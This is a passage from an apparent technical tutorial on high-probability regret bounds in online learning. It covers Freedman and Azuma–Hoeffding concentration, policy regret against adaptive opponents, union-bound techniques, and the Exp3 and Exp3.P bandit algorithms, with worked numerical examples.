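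Freedman's inequality takes the variance into account. Let V be the sum over rounds of the variance of Dₜ given the past, and suppose that no Dₜ exceeds R. As Tropp (2011) states it in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, the probability that the running sum of the Dₜ ever reaches x while the running total of the variances is still at most σ² is no more than

exp(−(x²/2)/(σ² + Rx/3)).

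Setting this equal to δ and solving for x shows that, if V never exceeds σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ

D₁ + … + D_T ≤ √(2σ² ln(1/δ)) + (2R/3) ln(1/δ).

The main term now depends on the variance and not on the number of rounds.

For losses between 0 and 1, the square of a loss is at most the loss itself, so the variance of Dₜ is at most pₜ·ℓₜ. V is therefore at most the learner's total average loss, which is 67.5 in the example. With δ = 0.01, the bound on luck is 24.9 + 3.1 = 28, and the realised regret is at most about 46 instead of 169.

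The bound needs a value of σ² fixed in advance, but against a reacting opponent V is itself random. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a ready-made remedy. If V is certain to be at most ψ², then for any whole number m, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|D₁ + … + D_T| ≤ √(8 max{V, ψ²/2ᵐ} ln(2m/δ)) + (4R/3) ln(2m/δ).

The bound now contains the actual V, but it has larger constants and an extra factor of m inside the logarithm, where m is the number of times the range of possible variances is halved. For 10,000 rounds with losses in [0,1], ψ² is 2,500, and m = 12 is enough to bring ψ²/2ᵐ below 1. With δ = 0.01, the factor of 12 raises the logarithm from 5.3 to 7.8.

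A different way to keep luck from dominating is to accept a small percentage of extra loss. For any γ > 0 and any total average loss A,

√(2A ln(1/δ)) ≤ γA + ln(1/δ)/(2γ),

and the last term does not grow with T. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, use a trade of this kind. In their example two players each choose one of two bins and pay a cost that rises with the number of players in the bin. If both choose at random, neither bin is better on average, yet the costs the players actually pay per round still fluctuate by an amount of order 1/√T. By comparing the learner with slightly more than the best action's loss, they obtain a high-probability bound in which the chance term shrinks like 1/T, up to logarithms.

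### Bounds that hold in every round

A player who wants to stop when things look bad, or who checks the regret every day, needs a bound that holds throughout the game.

The same bound holds for all rounds up to a fixed T at once. The quantity exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₜ) − λ²t/8) starts at 1 and, by Hoeffding's lemma, never rises on average from one round to the next. Suppose the learner stops watching the first time its total luck reaches x. The quantity is then at least exp(λx − λ²T/8), and its average is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching x within T rounds is at most exp(−2x²/T). In the example, the total luck stays below 152 in all of the first 10,000 rounds with probability 99%. Tropp's proof of Freedman's inequality uses the same argument, which is why the word "ever" appears in the inequality's statement.

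The weakness is that 152 is no use in round 100, where no regret can exceed 100. To get a bound that suits each round, divide time into blocks, with block j running from round 2ʲ⁻¹ to round 2ʲ − 1, and allow block j a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). These add up to δ over all j, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every round t of every block satisfies

D₁ + … + Dₜ ≤ √(2ʲ ln(j(j + 1)/δ) / 2).

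This bound is of order √(t ln ln t), since 2ʲ is at most 2t and j grows like log₂ t. For δ = 0.01, it is 285 in round 10,000, compared with 152 for a bound that covers only that round. A falling learning rate guarantees regret of at most √(t ln K) after every round, and adding this brings the total in round 10,000 to 437. Both terms tend to zero when divided by t, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so the learner is Hannan consistent.

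### What the benchmark means when the opponent reacts

So far, we have compared the learner with fixed actions played against the opponents' actual moves. When an opponent reacts to the learner, the learner can do well in that comparison and still play badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, two simple strategies compare as follows.

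| Learner's strategy | Total payoff | External regret | Shortfall from the best fixed action, counting the opponent's reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Always cooperate | 60 | 40 | 0 |

The defector gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99. Its opponent cooperated once and defected 99 times, and defecting is the best reply to both moves, so the defector has no external regret. The cooperator earns 60, nearly three times as much. But its opponent cooperated in all 100 rounds, and defecting against those moves would have earned 100, so the cooperator's external regret is 40.

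No-regret rules earn less here than always cooperating. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating earns at least 0.2 less in the current round than defecting. A learner that cooperates k times therefore has external regret of at least 0.2k, so sublinear regret requires it to cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds. With the usual η for 1,000 rounds, multiplicative weights cooperates at most about 47 times on average, because the cumulative payoff advantage of defecting grows by at least 0.2 every round. Its expected payoff is below 230, while always cooperating earns 600.

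Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why external regret is a poor measure when the adversary reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's loss with the loss of a different sequence of actions, but assumes the adversary would still react to the original sequence, which could never happen. An algorithm can also have low regret either by reducing its own loss or by provoking the adversary into making every alternative equally bad, in which case, they write, it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

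### Policy regret

Their replacement is policy regret. Let fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the loss in round t as a function of all the learner's actions so far, so that the opponents' reactions are part of fₜ. The policy regret is

E[Σₜ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The second sum is the loss the learner would have suffered if it had played y from the start and the opponents had reacted to that. Against an oblivious adversary, the losses don't depend on the learner's earlier actions, so policy regret equals pseudo-regret. Against tit-for-tat, it is the last column of the table.

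*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) takes up the question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. Tit-for-tat shows that it need not. Always defecting earns 0.2T + 0.8, and each cooperation adds at most 0.6 to that, since it gives up at least 0.2 at once and gains at most 0.8 in the next round. With k cooperations the policy regret is therefore at least 0.4T − 0.6k − 0.8, while the external regret is at least 0.2k. It follows that

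3 × external regret + policy regret ≥ 0.4T − 0.8,

and no way of playing keeps both sublinear.

Policy regret is the more meaningful target, but no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a simple adversary. Let y be the action the learner is most likely to play in round 1, so its probability is at least 1/K. The adversary assigns every action zero loss in round 1. In every later round, it assigns every action loss 1 if the learner played y in round 1, and loss 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is at least (T − 1)/K, while playing any action other than y throughout would have given zero loss. External regret is still zero, because all actions have equal losses in every round.

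This is why some papers report regret of order √T against "adaptive" adversaries while others prove that regret of order T is unavoidable. The √T results use external regret, as *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) points out.

### Opponents who forget

The adversary in the impossibility proof penalizes the learner for its first action in every later round. Suppose instead that the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current action and its m previous ones. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent, with m = 1.

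Against an opponent with memory m, Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert an ordinary learner into one with low policy regret by slowing it down. The learner draws an action, plays it for τ rounds in a row, and then updates once, using the average loss over those rounds. Only the first m rounds of each batch can still reflect the previous action. In the other τ − m, the opponent behaves as it would if the learner had always played the current one. If the ordinary learner's regret after J updates is at most R(J), and τ > m, the policy regret is at most

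τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term grows with τ because the learner updates less often. The second term is the loss from the contaminated rounds, of which there are at most m in each of the T/τ batches. When R(J) is of order √J, the best τ is of order T^(1/3) and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

The learner only sees what happens when it holds the action it chose, so the method needs a rule designed for bandit feedback. With Exp3, a bandit version of multiplicative weights, the bound is (m + 1)(7K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) plus smaller terms. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat over a million rounds, the learner holds each action for τ ≈ 47 rounds, which is long enough to experience the retaliation that defecting brings. The bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round, which guarantees an expected payoff of about 0.557 per round, close to the 0.6 from always cooperating. Over 1,000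 rounds, however, the same bound allows a shortfall of 0.43 per round, which is more than the difference between cooperating and defecting.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari left open whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues answered this in 2013 for losses whose range may drift over time. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) answered it for bandit feedback with losses in [0,1]. The table shows how the best achievable policy regret grows with T, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions.

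| Opponent | Full information | Bandit feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a charge of 1 for each change of action | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Bounded memory (m of 2 or more) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unbounded memory | T | T |

The T^(2/3) entry for full information relies on the drifting losses.

The lower bound for bandits uses two actions whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^(−1/3). A learner who stays with one action sees only the walk and learns nothing about which action is better. Detecting the gap against noise of constant size takes about T^(2/3) switches, and each switch adds 1 to the loss. A learner who switches less often cannot tell which action is better and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which again adds up to about T^(2/3) over T rounds. An ordinary random walk would soon leave the interval [0,1], so Dekel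 and colleagues replace it with one in which each round's value is a sum of at most about log₂ T random steps.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settles the remaining logarithm. For K actions and unit switching costs, the best achievable regret is, up to a constant factor,

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / ln^(2/3)(2 + T/K),

or T if that is smaller. Playing one action throughout each batch is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches at random moments inside a block, at most four times, and gives extra weight to the losses observed close to a switch. The result covers oblivious losses with a switching charge, and not every opponent with bounded memory.

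### Opponents with a stable way of reacting

The T^(2/3) lower bounds rely on losses that can change arbitrarily over time. If the opponent's way of reacting stays the same, the learner can gradually work it out. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games with a state that changes with the players' actions. They prove that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes its way of reacting. Learning remains hard against an opponent with bounded memory and a fixed way of reacting when the learner has exponentially many strategies, because the opponent's response to one strategy might be unrelated to its response to any other. When they also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies, they achieve policy regret of order √T.

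*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this rate to games where the players see only signals of the state. The learner keeps a set of models consistent with its data, picks the most favourable one, and plays the best policy for it over a stretch of episodes. The maximum length of a stretch doubles each time, and a stretch ends early if the data contradict the model. With this schedule, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order m ln T to the regret, whereas fixed batches add Tm/τ. A lower bound shows that the √T rate is the best possible. The upper bound requires that the opponent follow a fixed rule whose response varies smoothly with the learner's policy, and that the signals reveal enough about the state. The paper also covers opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

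Liu and colleagues compare the learner's play with a stronger benchmark, an alternative strategy that can also react to the history and change over time. They prove that some opponent can force linear regret if the alternative changes too quickly, or if either it or the opponent has perfect recall. Limiting an opponent's memory to the last round is not enough, because it can store information in its own actions. For example, an opponent who cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round needs to remember only that round, yet it defects forever after a single defection.

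One of their algorithms brings the average regret on this benchmark below any ε once T is large compared with Δ/ε⁴, where Δ is the total amount by which the opponents' strategies and the alternative change. The opponents must have a fixed memory length and play every action with some minimum probability after every history. Tit-for-tat fails the second condition, but a version that occasionally plays at random satisfies it. After each round, the algorithm also uses the opponents' full strategies, including how they would have responded to histories that did not occur.

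A simpler algorithm controls a weaker form of regret, which compares the learner's play with alternatives that differ from it in one round at a time. Liu and colleagues tested it in the stag hunt, where two players each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares, and a lone stag hunter gets 0.1. Across 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, pairs of learners reached the stag outcome more often when minimising this regret. The theorem behind the algorithm assumes opponents who react much less than tit-for-tat does. In a two-player game, an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.8 after one history must cooperate with probability at least 0.7 after every other.

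## Combining several high-probability statements with the union bound

A game with ten learners has ten bounds on realised regret, plus error bands for any estimated payoffs. The union bound limits the chance that at least one of these fails in a single run.

Suppose there are m statements, and statement j fails with probability at most δⱼ. Let X be the number of statements that fail. The expected value of X is the sum of the m failure probabilities, because expectations add even when the quantities depend on each other. If at least one statement fails, X is at least 1, so Markov's inequality gives

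P(at least one fails) = P(X ≥ 1) ≤ E[X] ≤ δ₁ + … + δₘ.

The m statements therefore all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δₘ). This bound applies whatever the statements are about, and their failures need not be independent. It also applies to an infinite list of statements, as long as the sum is finite.

The union bound makes it easy to reuse existing results. In *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits*, Brukhim, Cesa-Bianchi and Ciliberto (2026) turn a low-memory full-information learner into one for bandit feedback. The original learner's regret bound fails with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/(KT). They add an Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the randomness of the draws, which has its own small failure probability. The probability that either bound fails is at most the sum of the two, so neither proof has to change.

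### Dividing the failure probability

The simplest split gives each of the m statements a failure probability of δ/m. Any other split works if the shares add up to at most δ, and an unequal split is better when some statements affect the final bound more. Suppose statement j contributes cⱼ ln(1/δⱼ) to the final bound, like the last term of Freedman's inequality. Moving a tiny probability ε from statement i to statement j raises the total by about εcᵢ/δᵢ and lowers it by about εcⱼ/δⱼ. These changes cancel at the best split, so each δⱼ is proportional to cⱼ. With c₁ = 100, c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.01, equal shares give a total of 535 and the best shares give 471.

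A statement about every round t = 1, 2, 3, … needs infinitely many shares, which cannot all be equal. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares 6δ/(π²t²) add up to exactly δ. The bound on the learner's total luck in round t becomes

√(t ln(π²t²/(6δ)) / 2),

where the logarithm is larger than ln(1/δ) by about 2 ln t. For δ = 0.01 the bound is 343 in round 10,000, compared with 285 from the doubling blocks in the previous section and 152 for a bound that covers only that round. Splitting δ over single rounds is wasteful for a running total, because the total hardly changes from one round to the next and a separate share for each round mostly pays for the same failure again. It makes more sense when each round brings a new statement about new data.

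### What the extra statements cost

Suppose n learners each run multiplicative weights with 10 actions for 10,000 rounds, and we want all n realised regrets to be within their bounds with probability 99%. Each learner gets a failure probability of δ/n, so its bound becomes

√(T ln K / 2) + √(T ln(n/δ) / 2).

The bound is 259 for one learner, 293 for 10 and 347 for 1,000. It grows by only about a third from one learner to 1,000 because the Azuma–Hoeffding tail is exponential, so this increase is enough to make each learner's failure a thousand times less likely.

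Combining guarantees on expected regret loosens the bound much more, by a factor of n/δ. Markov's inequality applies only to non-negative quantities, but regret can be negative, because a learner that changes its play over time may beat every fixed action. For example, a learner whose regret is −100 in 90% of runs and 900 in the other 10% has an expected regret of 0. We therefore need a bound B on the expected value of the positive part, max(regret, 0). Markov's inequality then shows that each learner's regret reaches nB/δ with probability at most δ/n. By the union bound, all n regrets are below nB/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

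For multiplicative weights with 10 actions, B = 1.32√T is enough. Expected-play regret contributes 1.07√T. The positive part of the learner's luck averages at most 0.25√T, because the luck has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most √T/2. Over 10,000 rounds B is 132, so with δ = 0.01, B/δ is about 13,200 even for a single learner, which is more than the learner could lose. The table shows how many rounds each method needs to guarantee, with probability 99%, that every learner's regret is at most 0.05 per round.

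| Number of learners | Exponential tails | Markov's inequality only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,700 | 7 million |
| 10 | 3,400 | 700 million |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 7 trillion |

The two columns describe the same learners and differ only in the proof. A bound on the variance gives a result between the two, because Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the deviation by √(n/δ) times the standard deviation.

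### How loose the bound is

If ten statements each fail with probability 0.005, then by the union bound the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.05. If the failures are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.0489. If we could prove independence, each statement could fail with probability 0.00512 and the total would still be 0.05, which would narrow a Hoeffding error band by about 0.2%.

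More generally, if independent failures have probabilities that add up to s ≤ 1, the chance of at least one failure is at least 1 − e^(−s), which is at least 0.63s. Independence doesn't remove the ln n either. If n learners toss separate fair coins in every round, the largest total loss among them is about √(T ln n / 2) above average when n and T are large.

The bound is exact when no two statements can fail together. It is loosest when they always fail together. In the example, the true chance of any failure would then be 0.005 instead of 0.05.

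This complete overlap occurs in a simple game. In each round, n players each draw a fair bit, and all of them receive a payoff of 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Whatever the others drew, a player's own bit decides the parity, so each player's average payoff over its own draw is ½. Every player's luck in the round is therefore the difference between ½ and the shared payoff, which is the same for all n players even though their bits are independent.

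Suppose we want to bound the sum of the players' luck over T rounds. Bounding each player separately and applying the union bound gives n√(T ln(n/δ)/2). Bounding the sum directly removes the n inside the logarithm. Because the exponential function is convex, exp(λ × the players' average luck) is at most the average of the n values exp(λ × each player's luck). By Hoeffding's lemma, each of these has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8) given the past. The average luck therefore obeys the same Azuma–Hoeffding bound as one player's luck, and the sum is at most

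n√(T ln(1/δ) / 2)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument works in any game with losses between 0 and 1 in which the players draw independently given the past. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the bounds on the summed luck are as follows.

| Method | 10 players | 1,000 players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bound per player, then the union bound | 1,858 | 239,900 |
| Direct bound on the sum | 1,517 | 151,700 |
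| Direct bound if the players' luck were independent | 480 | 4,800 |

The factor n remains because the sum equals n times the luck of a single fair coin, and that luck exceeds 116 in about 1% of runs. Only independence, or something close to it, would reduce n to √n. In other games, the direct bound can also miss one player's bad luck if the other players' good luck offsets it. A proof that needs every player's regret to be small therefore still has to include the ln n.

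The two-bin game of Foster and colleagues is the two-player parity game with payoffs on a different scale. Each player's cost is 1 when alone in a bin and 2 when sharing it, so their costs are always equal. Foster and colleagues' high-probability guarantee for the total cost of n learners has an error term proportional to (n/T) ln(n log₂(T)/δ). With 10 learners, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, removing the n from the logarithm would shrink this term by about 25%, while removing the n in front would shrink it by 90%.

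### Why a proof should not condition on a good event

When learners estimate their payoffs, a proof usually relies on a confidence event, in which every estimate stays within its error band throughout the game. Assuming this event from the start can invalidate the concentration bounds that the rest of the proof uses, even if the proof adds the event's failure probability at the end.

Conditioning on a good run can bias the learner's luck. Suppose that in each of two rounds, the luck is independently +½ or −½ with equal probability, and call a run good unless both rounds have −½. Three equally likely outcomes are good, and the first round has +½ in two of them, so its luck has mean 1/6 instead of 0 given that the run is good. If the first round of a good run has −½, the second must have +½. After conditioning, the luck is no longer a martingale difference sequence, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality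 does not apply.

A confidence event has the same effect because it concerns the whole run, so knowing that the error bands will hold until the end gives information about draws that have not happened yet. *On the method of typical bounded differences* (2012) warns against this shortcut and notes that it seems to have caused confusion in earlier papers.

Conditioning on a good event after finishing the proof barely changes the probability bounds. If the good event has probability 0.99, an event with probability at most 0.01 has conditional probability at most 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101. It is a mistake, however, to condition first and then treat the next draw as if its distribution had not changed.

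The repair is to change the process so that its bound holds in every run:

1. Let Wₜ be 1 if every error band has held up to the start of round t, and 0 otherwise. This is settled before the draw in round t.
2. Replace the luck Dₜ by WₜDₜ. Its mean is still zero given the past, because Wₜ is already fixed. If the range of Dₜ is under control only while the bands hold, the range of WₜDₜ is under control always.
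3. Apply the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to the sum of the WₜDₜ, without assuming anything about the bands. This bound fails with probability at most δ/2.
4. Intersect with the confidence event, which also fails with probability at most δ/2. When both hold, every Wₜ is 1, so the bound applies to the original sum.

*Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (2024) uses an indicator of this kind, which equals 1 in every episode as long as the learner's estimates are optimistic, meaning at least as high as the true values. In combinatorics, *On the intersecting family process* (2023) instead tracks how far the size of a shrinking random set strays from its predicted course, and freezes the recorded deviation at its last value once the good event fails. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* replaces a martingale whose step sizes are bounded only by a random quantity with a modified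 martingale whose steps never exceed a fixed number.

Clipping a single quantity can be enough. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study games that run in episodes of H steps, where the learner adds an exploration bonus to uncertain estimates. In the analysis, they cap each bonus at H, so the bonuses in an episode add up to at most H² even if the estimates are badly wrong. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then applies to the difference between expected and actual bonuses in every run, and they use the confidence event afterwards.

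### A moment bound that survives the failure of optimism

The same problem arises in a proof about multiplicative weights in Chen and Zhang's *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their learner acts in an environment whose state changes in unknown ways, and must find a nearly optimal policy for each of M known reward functions. Each episode lasts H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so a policy's value is between 0 and H.

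In each phase, the learner trains on reward functions drawn in proportion to their weights. For every reward function, it then computes an optimistic estimate v⁺ of the value of its current policies, and a conservative estimate v⁻ from fresh data. It multiplies the reward function's weight by exp((v⁺ − v⁻)/H), so that reward functions with a large gap between the estimates get more training.

As in the regret proof for multiplicative weights, a reward function with large gaps forces the total weight to be large. The upper bound on the total weight requires a bound on the expected value of exp((v⁺ − v⁻)/H) in each phase, given the past. Let v be the true value of the policies. Chen and Zhang construct the conservative estimate so that

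E[exp((v⁻ − v)/H)] ≤ 1

in every phase. Optimism, v⁺ ≥ v, holds only with high probability, and the expected value also includes runs in which it fails. They therefore work with

Y = (max{v⁺, v} − v⁻)/H.

This is always between −1 and 1. Since max{v⁺, v} is at least v, the condition on v⁻ gives E[e^(−Y)] ≤ 1. For y between −1 and 1, e^(−y) is at least 1 − y + y²/3, so E[Y²] ≤ 3E[Y]. In the same range, e^y is at most 1 + y + y², and therefore

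E[exp((v⁺ − v⁻)/H)] ≤ E[e^Y] ≤ 1 + 4E[Y].

Without the maximum, this bound can be false. For example, if H = 1, v = v⁻ = 0.8 and v⁺ = 0.3, then optimism fails, and exp(v⁺ − v⁻) is about 0.61, which exceeds 1 + 4(v⁺ − v⁻) = −1. With the maximum, Y is 0 and the bound is 1, so it holds.

Multiplying the phases together and applying Markov's inequality bounds the total gap of every reward function, with a failure probability of at most δ/64. Chen and Zhang wait until after this step to intersect with the event that optimism holds, where max{v⁺, v} equals v⁺. The number of reward functions, M, appears in the bound through the term H ln(64M/δ). It comes from the equal starting weights of 1/M, so the Markov step needs no union bound over reward functions.

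The complete proof splits δ unequally, with δ/16 for optimism and δ/64 for each of several other events. The shares total at most 49δ/256. Using all of δ would reduce each logarithm by only about 1.65, so there is little reason to tune the shares.

Their guarantee requires a number of episodes that grows like ln M, apart from slower-growing factors. In experiments on random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, raising M from 4 to 128 increased the estimated number of episodes needed from about 1,240 to 3,153. That is a factor of 2.5, while ln M grows by a factor of 3.5. These experiments targeted an average worst-case error of 0.1 over eight runs, so they support the slow growth in M but do not test the failure probability.

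### Bounds at times and sample sizes that depend on the data

A bound that holds with probability 99% in any given round need not hold with probability 99% in a round chosen after looking at the data. With fair-coin losses, the learner's total luck exceeds √(t ln(1/δ)/2) in any fixed round t with probability at most δ. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings grow like √(t ln ln t / 2), which is faster than this bound, so the luck is certain to exceed it in some round. Someone who waits for such a round before applying the bound will be wrong every time, although the wait may be extremely long for small δ.

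This problem arises naturally in learning because how often a learner tries an action depends on the action's past payoffs. Suppose an action gives a payoff of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner tries it a second time only if the first payoff was 1. With probability ½ the observed average is 0. Otherwise it is ½ or 1 with equal probability, with mean ¾. The expected observed average is therefore 3/8, although the true mean is ½ and the average of any fixed number of tries would be unbiased.

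The union bound fixes this. We can treat each action's payoffs as a list written in advance, from which the learner reads the next entry whenever it plays the action. For every fixed n, the first n entries are an ordinary independent sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. A union bound over n = 1, …, T makes all T error bands hold simultaneously, including the one for the number of times the learner actually plays the action. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ) in each band.

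Lin and colleagues apply this argument to every player, objective, state, joint action and step at once. With 2 players, 2 objectives, 10 states, 4 joint actions, 5 steps and 10,000 episodes, this gives 8 million statements about rewards. For δ = 0.01, the logarithm in their error bands is 23.3, so the bands are only about 2.2 times as wide as they would be with ln(1/δ) in its place.

The same difficulty arises when the learner chooses a function after seeing the data. It uses its estimated transition probabilities to average a value function computed from the same observations, so a bound for one fixed function is not enough. Lin and colleagues bound the total absolute error of the estimated probabilities. With S states, this error is the largest of 2^S signed sums of the individual errors, one for each choice of plus or minus signs. A union bound over these sums adds only S ln 2 to the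 logarithm, and the resulting guarantee holds simultaneously for every function with values between 0 and H.

Chen and Zhang similarly list every possible record of which batches of data the learner uses in each episode, prove their bound for all of these records at once, and only then apply it to the record that occurred.

For running totals, a time-uniform bound avoids the union over rounds altogether, and so also covers a round chosen from the data. The earlier bound on the learner's luck in all rounds up to T is a case of Ville's inequality: if a non-negative quantity never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches a is at most its expected starting value divided by a. *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration* (2014) uses quantities of this kind, including

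exp(λMₜ − (λ²/6)(2Vₜ + Qₜ)),

where Mₜ is the sum of the martingale differences so far, Vₜ the sum of their variances given the past, and Qₜ the sum of their squares. It never rises on average for any λ, and the steps need no fixed limit on their size. As with the doubling blocks, the cost of covering all rounds then grows only like ln ln t, which is about 2.2 in round 10,000, compared with about 18.4 for the shares 6δ/(π²t²).

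## Learning when only one's own payoff is seen

Multiplicative weights updates every action's weight after every round, so it needs the losses of actions the learner did not play. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it played. The name comes from a gambler who faces K slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and sees only what the chosen machine pays. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) dropped the usual statistical assumptions about the machines. Its learner estimates the whole loss vector from the one entry it sees and runs multiplicative weights on the estimates.

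### Importance weighting and Exp3

The estimate divides the observed loss by the probability of the action played:

ℓ̂ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) if aₜ = a, and 0 otherwise.

If an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.6, its estimated loss is 0.6/0.1 = 6 when it is played and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. In general, the average is pₜ(a) × ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a), so the estimate is unbiased for every action with positive probability, even against an adaptive adversary.

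Multiplicative weights with these estimates is the algorithm Exp3. The potential proof needs one change. Estimates can be far larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, but they are never negative, and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. Using ln(1 + z) ≤ z as well, the total weight satisfies

ln(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ) ≤ −η Σₐ pₜ(a)ℓ̂ₜ(a) + (η²/2) Σₐ pₜ(a)ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

Only the action played contributes to these sums. The first is exactly ℓₜ(aₜ), and the second is ℓₜ(aₜ)²/pₜ(aₜ), which is at most 1/pₜ(aₜ). Adding up the rounds and using the same lower bound on the final weight as before gives, for every action a,

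Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓ̂ₜ(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ 1/pₜ(aₜ).

The expected value of 1/pₜ(aₜ) is Σₐ pₜ(a) × 1/pₜ(a) = K. Taking expectations therefore bounds the pseudo-regret by (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, and η = √(2 ln K / (KT)) turns this into

pseudo-regret ≤ √(2TK ln K).

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove this bound in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. They also prove a bound of 2√(TK ln K) for a learner who does not know T and lowers η over time. The first bound is always 2√K times the full-information bound. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, for example, the first bound is 679 and the full-information bound is 107.

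Worst-case regret must grow with some power of K. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for every learner there are random payoffs that force a pseudo-regret of at least √(TK)/20. The learner plays some action at most T/K times, which is too few to tell a success probability of ½ from one of ½ + √(K/T). If that action has the higher probability and the others have ½, a learner that misses it for most of the game has a regret of about T × √(K/T) = √(TK).

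### Why Exp3 can fail badly in a single run

In an example with two actions and 10,000 rounds, action A has loss 1 in the first 3,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, and action B has the opposite losses. A is better overall, with a total loss of 3,000 against 7,000 for B. If Exp3, run with η = 0.0083, has lowered A's probability to 0.0001 by round 2,000, then A's estimated total loss is about 1,100 above B's.

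In about 90% of runs from this point, the learner does not draw A in the next 1,000 rounds, so A's estimated total stays the same. Once the losses switch, B's estimated total catches up in about 1,100 rounds, the learner moves to A, and it finishes with a lower loss than either fixed action. In the other 10%, a single draw of A adds 10,000 to A's estimated total, and B's total cannot catch up in the remaining 7,000 rounds. The learner plays B to the end and has a regret of about 4,000.

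The pseudo-regret bound for this game is 167, and it holds because the runs that beat both actions offset the runs with very high regret. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improved High-Probability Regret for Adversarial Bandits with Time-Varying Feedback Graphs* that algorithms of this kind can suffer regret of order T with constant probability.

The cause is the variance of ℓ̂ₜ(a), which is of order 1/pₜ(a). The original version of Exp3 limited this variance by playing uniformly at random in a fraction γ of rounds, so that no probability fell below γ/K. But γ can't be much larger than 1/√T without adding too much to the regret, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the variance of an action's estimated total can then still be of order T^(3/2). For T = 10,000, that is a standard deviation of around 1,000, while the target for regret is a multiple of √T = 100.

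### Exp3.P: a bonus and forced exploration

Exp3.P, the high-probability version by Auer and colleagues, combines uniform play with deliberately biased payoff estimates. With payoffs written as uₜ(a) = 1 − ℓₜ(a), the learner adds a bonus of β/pₜ(a) to each action's importance-weighted payoff estimate, whether or not it played that action, so the actions it is least likely to play get the largest bonuses.

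The bonus is just large enough to cover the estimation error. Let D be an action's true payoff in a round minus its importance-weighted estimate. Given the past, D has mean zero, its variance is at most 1/pₜ(a), and it never exceeds 1. Since e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² for x ≤ 1, any β ≤ 1 gives

E[exp(βD)] ≤ 1 + β²/pₜ(a) ≤ exp(β²/pₜ(a)).

Subtracting the bonus from D multiplies the left side by exp(−β²/pₜ(a)), so it is at most 1. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the K actions then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's true total payoff exceeds its estimated total by more than ln(K/δ)/β.

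Uniform play has a separate purpose in the proof. It caps each estimate at (1 + β)K/γ, so that η times an estimate stays below 1 and the inequality for e^x applies to the weights too. With suitable β, η and γ, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi obtain a realised regret of at most

5.15√(TK ln(K/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, their γ is 0.05, so the learner plays at random in about 500 rounds. If one action never loses and the other nine always do, this alone costs about 450, however quickly the learner finds the good action.

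### Exp3-IX: a larger denominator

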